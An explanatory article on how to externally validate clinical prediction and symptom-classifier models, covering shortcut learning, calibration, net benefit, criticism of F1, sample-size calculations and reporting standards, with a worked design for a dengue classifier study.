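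A classifier may also perform worse at a second hospital because the two hospitals define the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues checked such alternative explanations more carefully than most studies do. In their second COVID-19 dataset, the labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. They therefore relabelled it, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in performance remained, as it did when they tried simpler networks, which leaves shortcuts as the best explanation.

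Even when a score doesn't fall on other patients, the labels may be wrong. Pinto Neto and Pinho note that specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly only about 80% to 84% of the time, and that 161 of the 264 studies they reviewed don't state how patients were diagnosed. If 84% of the labels are right, a model that matches 95% of all the labels can diagnose at most 89% of patients correctly. Research volunteers may have clearer diagnoses than average, in which case the limit would be higher.

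Many external tests change several things at once. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026), AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 and precision from 43.8% to 22.3%. In the external data, diabetes was less common (13.3% instead of 18.5%), the risk factors were distributed differently, and people reported their own diabetes instead of having a laboratory test. The reported 43.8% doesn't fit the paper's own recall, specificity and prevalence, which give a precision of 36%. With recall and specificity unchanged, the lower prevalence reduces this to 28%, and the observed falls in recall and specificity reduce it further to 24%. Prevalence therefore probably accounts for most of the fall in precision, but it can't explain the fall in AUC. The results can't show whether AUC fell because of the different people or the different labels.

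The same problem affects a program that estimates blood pressure in the lungs from heart ultrasound, described in *AI-Enabled Accurate Non-Invasive Assessment of Pulmonary Hypertension Progression via Multi-Modal Echocardiography* (2025). Its average error rose from 5.1 to 9.2 mmHg at eight other hospitals. The paper calls this a slight degradation. The developers blame differences in devices and image quality, but the new patients were also much sicker, with typical pressures of 52 mmHg instead of 33. Comparing only patients with similar pressures, or only images from similar devices, might have shown which difference mattered more.

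### Symptom texts

All these results come from scans, recordings and medical measurements. Ahmed's study of the Symptom2Disease texts did not include an external test.

The average fall in radiology is a poor guide to the result of such a test. A typed description has no scanner settings or hospital markings, which removes some of the causes of a fall. But a classifier could use the writer's habits as a shortcut, much like the letters on the X-rays. Many of the scan studies also tested for only one disease, whereas with 24 diseases a fall in the average score could be concentrated in a few of them.

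## An external validation that would justify trust

An external validation at clinics could show how well a symptom classifier works on patients who resemble its intended users. Most of the safeguards have to be in place before anyone sees a result, because choices made afterwards can easily favour the model.

### Before the first patient

The developer first freezes the classifier by saving its weights, its list of diseases, the code that prepares the text, and any probability threshold that triggers an action. The software that runs the model also needs to stay the same, because Ahmed's model without fine-tuning gave slightly different results on a local machine and on Cloudflare's servers. If the developer changes anything after seeing how the model classified the new patients, the test has to start again with other patients.

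Next, the researchers write down the intended use in more detail than "diagnoses 24 diseases." They specify who types the description, who reads the answer, and what that person then does differently. For example, adults at a walk-in clinic might describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the doctor might order a dengue blood test whenever the model gives dengue a probability of at least 5%.

The threshold should come from that decision. A threshold of 5% means doctors would accept up to 19 unnecessary tests for each case found. Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic such as Youden's J, which treats recall and specificity as equally important. They also found that doctors may not agree on a single threshold. For their model of ovarian tumours, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a study should fix a range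 in advance and report results across it.

Finally, the researchers publish their analysis plan, which names the main measures, the subgroups, the rules for blank or unreadable texts, and the result that would count as good enough. With 24 diseases, several clinics and half a dozen metrics to choose from, a team without a plan will almost always find an impressive result to report in the abstract.

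### Enrolment and the true diagnosis

The study should enrol consecutive patients, meaning everyone who comes to the clinic and fits the classifier's intended use, until the sample is large enough. The sample will then include mild, early and confusing cases, as well as people with none of the listed diseases. Some patients will have two of these diseases, and the study plan has to specify whether naming one of them counts as correct.

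Someone who hasn't seen the model's prediction must then diagnose each patient. A doctor who has just read "dengue, 98%" may be more inclined to record dengue, which would inflate the model's measured accuracy. Every patient also needs the same tests. If only patients the model labels as having dengue get a dengue blood test, the cases it missed may never be found, and its recall will look perfect.

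Blinding is harder for a symptom classifier than for one that reads scans. In *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging a study's risk of bias, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) ask whether the outcome was assessed "without use or knowledge of predictor data". A laboratory can test blood for dengue or malaria without knowing what the patient wrote. But doctors diagnose migraine mainly from what the patient tells them, which is also what the classifier reads. The best available solution is probably to have a doctor question and examine the patient without seeing the typed text.

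Where a diagnosis depends on judgement, the study should also measure how often doctors agree with each other. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. If experts disagree that often, a classifier's measured accuracy will depend heavily on whose labels the researchers use.

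### Calibration and net benefit

The results should include recall and precision for every disease, with confidence intervals and the full confusion matrix. The matrix needs an extra row for patients who have none of the listed diseases, showing which labels they received and how often the model was highly confident. Results should also be reported by subgroup, because a classifier that learned from fluent English descriptions may do worse for people who write in a second language.

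The study should run a word-counting model on the same texts, since such a model beat the large one in Ahmed's test. It should also record the diagnoses doctors made without either model. Giving doctors only the typed text would fairly compare how well they and the classifier interpret it, but in a clinic the alternative to the classifier is a doctor who can examine the patient.

To check calibration, researchers group patients by predicted probability and compare that probability with the share who turned out to have the disease. The observed/expected ratio and the calibration slope help summarise the resulting plot. The ratio is the number of actual cases divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The slope is 1 when the probabilities are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too close to 0% and 100%.

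Van Calster and colleagues illustrate these measures with ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, tested on 894 new patients. Its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked the patients well, and its slope of 0.93 was close to ideal. But the observed/expected ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. AUC doesn't measure this kind of error. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be too low to recommend extensive surgery even for a woman who almost certainly had cancer.

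Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's answers does more good than harm. For N patients and a threshold t, it is:

Net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary operations cancel out one cancer that gets the right operation. The 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer, give these results:

| Who gets extensive surgery | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Net benefit |
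|---|---|---|---|
| Those ADNEX puts at 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.44 |
| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.43 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary operation and misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, avoiding 296 operations offsets about 33 missed cancers, so using the model is better, but only by the equivalent of 13 cancers in 894 women. An AUC of 0.91 does not show how small that gain is. The gain is small here because nearly half the women had cancer and doctors consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary operation.

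Net benefit is only as good as the threshold used to calculate it, so researchers usually plot it over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable. The threshold must also be tied to a definite action. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, which tested a model that predicts who will stay in hospital longer after lung surgery, treats its net benefit as only descriptive because no action was tied to a threshold.

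### The case against F1 in clinical evaluation

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. They allow recall and precision as descriptive additions but warn against F1. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same recommendations.

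One of their objections is that F1 depends on which group counts as positive. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX has an F1 of 0.82 for finding malignant tumours and, with the same classifications, 0.76 for finding benign ones.

A more serious objection is that F1 can get worse when a model gets better. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for these women, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected them. This improved every measure that reaches its best value only when the probabilities are exactly right. But more women passed the 10% threshold, so recall rose, specificity fell, and accuracy and F1 became markedly worse. A developer who relied on F1 would have rejected the correction. F1 counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer, whereas doctors who use a 10% threshold treat a missed cancer as nine times as bad.

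Van Calster and colleagues argue that a disease's rarity and the harm from each error are separate issues, so adjusting a metric for rarity doesn't account for harm. They are responding to the usual defence of F1, which is that accuracy is misleading for rare diseases. Their argument seems right. Macro averaging does address the objection that F1 depends on which group counts as positive, since it includes every group. If a program outputs only a disease name, there are no probabilities to check for calibration.

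These points support reporting macro F1 as an extra description, but not relying on it to decide whether to use a classifier. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) work out how many patients a study needs to estimate F1 precisely, but they don't endorse F1 or other threshold-based measures without strong evidence to support their use, such as input from doctors and patients. Even then, they want calibration and AUC reported as well.

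### How many patients

To estimate a recall R to within a margin d, a study needs this many patients with the disease:

Cases = R × (1 − R) × (1.96 / d)²

Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of consecutive patients. For a recall of 0.95:

| Margin | Patients with the disease | Consecutive patients at 10% prevalence | Consecutive patients at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73 | 730 | 7,300 |
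| 0.02 | 457 | 4,570 | 45,700 |

These are minimum figures. The formula assumes a symmetrical interval, but if a classifier finds 69 of 73 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 0.87 to 0.98. It takes about 140 cases to keep the lower end at 0.90. Also, 7,300 patients will include 73 cases only on average, so a study would need to plan for about 8,500 patients to be 90% sure of getting at least 73 cases.

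The required sample size also depends on the expected result. If the true recall is 0.80, as Ahmed measured for dengue, estimating it with a margin of error of 0.05 takes 246 dengue cases, or 24,600 patients at 1% prevalence. Estimating precision can take fewer patients. In the imagined clinic where the model labels 48 of every 1,000 patients as dengue and eight of those labels are correct, the same margin takes about 214 dengue labels, or about 4,500 patients.

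Assessing calibration often requires more patients than assessing any threshold-based measure. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace it with four separate sample size calculations, for the observed/expected ratio, the calibration slope, AUC and net benefit. The validation study then uses the largest of the four sample sizes.

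Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will get worse; 43% did. Estimating the AUC required 347 patients and the observed/expected ratio 423, but the calibration slope required 949, of whom 408 would get worse. They also simulated studies of only 100 patients using a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients to whom the model gave a 90% risk, the estimated share who got worse ranged from about 60% to 100%, so a study of that size could make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated.

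These calculations are for yes-or-no outcomes, so for a classifier that covers 24 diseases, they would have to be repeated for each disease that matters. For a disease with 1% prevalence, a confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.25 for the observed/expected ratio requires about 7,600 patients, roughly as many as the first calculation gave for recall.

A study can meet its calculated sample size and still leave recall uncertain. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on heart complications of Kawasaki disease, calculated that it needed 330 patients with 33 complications, and had 443 with 43. The model's recall was 0.63, with a Wilson interval from 0.48 to 0.76. If recall matters, the sample-size calculation therefore needs to include it as a target.

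### Cheaper samples

Researchers can reduce these numbers by enriching the sample, so that the disease is more common in it than among the clinic's usual patients. For example, they can run the study during an outbreak, although the precision they measure will then apply only to outbreaks. If 30% of patients have dengue, researchers need only about 245 patients to get 73 cases, and they can still enroll patients consecutively.

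Another way is to recruit 73 people with each of the 24 diseases, or 1,752 in total. This makes it practical to estimate recall even for rare diseases. But as with any balanced dataset, precision depends on assumed prevalences, and the cases tend to be clear-cut.

A third option is to enrol everyone but confirm the diagnosis in only some of them. With 7,300 patients and the error rates assumed for the imagined clinic, the model would label about 350 as dengue. The researchers could give a blood test to all 350 and to a random tenth of the other 6,950, which takes about 1,045 tests instead of 7,300. This would measure precision as well as testing everyone would. But the model would have missed about 15 dengue cases, and the random tenth would contain only one or two of them on average. Because each one found would count as ten missed cases, the estimated recall would be 0.85 if the sample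 contained one and 0.66 if it contained three. Testing fewer patients is therefore worthwhile for measuring precision but not recall.

### What the standards ask for

Two recent checklists set out what researchers should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers prediction models in general. Its 27 items include the model's intended purpose and users, the reason for the sample size, any blinding, differences between the development and test data, and results with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Researchers must also say where to find the study protocol or state that there wasn't one.

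*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist of what researchers should report. It covers where and when they found the patients, whether they enrolled them consecutively, and who labelled the data and with what experience. It also covers what the patients without the disease had instead, and whether the disease is as common in the data as among the intended patients. For Symptom2Disease, nobody could report where the patients came from or who labelled the data, and the diseases do not occur at the same rates in the data as among the intended patients.

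A paper can follow these checklists fully and still describe a bad study. Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality and refer readers to PROBAST for that. In PROBAST's update, PROBAST+AI, Moons and colleagues provide 18 questions about how a model was evaluated. They ask whether the data are representative, whether the sample was large enough, whether there is evidence that the researchers avoided leakage, and whether the researchers repeated every development step inside cross-validation. They also ask whether developers who evened out the class sizes tested the model on data without that correction.

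PROBAST+AI does not require external validation. A study fails its question about the type of test only if it measures performance solely on the training data, so a careful internal validation can pass. It would still have to satisfy the questions about data sources and representativeness, which Symptom2Disease would probably fail.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI medical devices for approval, according to André and colleagues. That should discourage claims based on a few cases, but a large, unrepresentative dataset can still produce a narrow interval around an inaccurate estimate.

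### A later year, another clinic, another kind of clinic

How many models seem to have passed external validation depends on how the term is defined. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for infections in dialysis patients, found that one model (14%) had been externally validated under a strict definition and three (43%) under a looser one.

Testing a model on later patients at the same clinic is the easiest option. Because the patients are new, the test avoids most leakage and lucky model selection, and it can also show whether the model is going out of date. This happened to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery (Van Calster et al., 2023). Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality in Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. AUC showed no steady decline, so monitoring AUC alone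 would not have revealed the problem.

A test on later patients is weak evidence of how a model will perform at other hospitals, which may have different patients, equipment and practices. The lung surgery model's calibration slope was compatible with 1 in later patients, though only 74 of them had long stays, so the interval was wide. At other hospitals, the slope was well below 1, which the developers would have missed if they had tested only on later patients.

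Validating a classifier at another kind of clinic is a harder test still, because different patients are referred there. One study compared several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of the patients had malignant tumours, and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. At the other centres, 10% did, and the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93.

A classifier trained on Symptom2Disease has no original clinic, so it can't have a true test on later patients from the same clinic or on patients from another one. Its first test on patients would be in a new setting, probably a very different one.

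### Whether one validation is enough

Some journals require papers on new models to include an external validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and their co-authors question this requirement, partly because it tempts researchers to report whichever external test went well. They mainly argue that a single study only shows how a model performs in one place at one time. They cite a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but at a new site it could range from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see less than a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

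They therefore recommend validating a model locally before a hospital starts using it, then monitoring and updating it. They would not call any model "validated", even after good results at dozens of sites, though they accept such results would be reassuring. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* gives another reason to avoid the word: people may wrongly take it to mean a model is approved for use.

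Local validation is difficult for a small clinic, which will never see 7,300 patients in a reasonable time, let alone every few years. A sensible compromise would be one large study at many sites to measure how much performance varies between them, followed by a smaller check at each new clinic. If performance hardly varies, the local check can be limited. It could concentrate on prevalence and calibration, since calibration is usually more sensitive to a change of place or time than AUC is. For a disease that 10% of patients have, about 700 patients are enough to narrow the observed/expected ratio to between 0.8 and 1.25.

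A hospital that wants a model only for its own patients has little need for results from elsewhere. One good local study would justify using the model there, as long as the hospital's patients and work stay much the same. Monitoring gets harder once doctors see the model's answers, because their diagnoses are no longer independent of it. The hospital could hide the model's answers for a random sample of patients and check them against the doctors' diagnoses.

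External validation alone does not show that the classifier helps patients. A correct dengue label helps only if the doctor would otherwise have missed the disease or recognised it later, and a confident wrong label might stop the doctor from ordering a blood test. A trial could test this by randomly assigning clinics to use the classifier or not, then comparing how quickly patients get the right diagnosis and how they fare.

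The strictest standard in the review of dialysis models requires prospective external validation, full reporting of calibration, and a demonstrated effect on patient outcomes. None of the seven models met it. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models*, a review of 53 models for a lung disease of premature babies, also recommends studying a model's impact before anyone adopts it, and suggests using net benefit to screen out models that aren't worth a trial.

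Requiring a trial for every classifier would be excessive. If a doctor sees every patient anyway and the classifier only adds a list of suggestions, a good validation and continued monitoring may be enough. A trial seems necessary when the classifier's output can delay or replace a doctor's assessment, or change the treatment of a serious disease.

### A study of the dengue classifier

For Ahmed's fine-tuned model, a realistic study might enrol 1,000 consecutive adults at each of eight walk-in clinics over a full year, to cover both the dengue season and the quiet months. The patients would type their symptoms before seeing a doctor, and nobody at the clinic would see the model's answer. Every patient would have a dengue blood test, and doctors would diagnose the other diseases in the usual way, with a follow-up call a few weeks later. The word-counting models would classify the same texts.

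The study could show very different things for different diseases:

| Prevalence | Expected cases among 8,000 patients | What the study could show about recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | A recall of 0.95 to within about 0.02 |
| 1% | 80 | A recall of 0.95 to within about 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 8 | At least 0.63 if the model finds all eight |

If dengue averages 1% over the year, each clinic would contribute about ten cases, no more than Ahmed had in the original test. The study could therefore estimate recall for dengue across all eight clinics but not at any one of them. Because patients at the same clinic resemble each other, the true margins would also be somewhat wider than those in the table. The researchers would have to report the model as untested for the rarest diseases.

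Net benefit would show whether the dengue labels are worth acting on. Suppose the model again finds eight of ten dengue cases per 1,000 patients, with 40 false alarms, and that doctors accept 19 unnecessary blood tests per case found. The model's net benefit is 8/1,000 − (40/1,000)/19, or 0.0059, compared with 0 for testing nobody and −0.042 for testing everyone. If doctors accepted no more than five unnecessary tests per case, the model would be no better than testing nobody.

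The clinics might still do better to let doctors decide whom to test than to follow the model's labels. For example, if doctors would have ordered blood tests for nine of the ten dengue patients and for 40 others, their net benefit would be 0.0069, which is higher than the model's.
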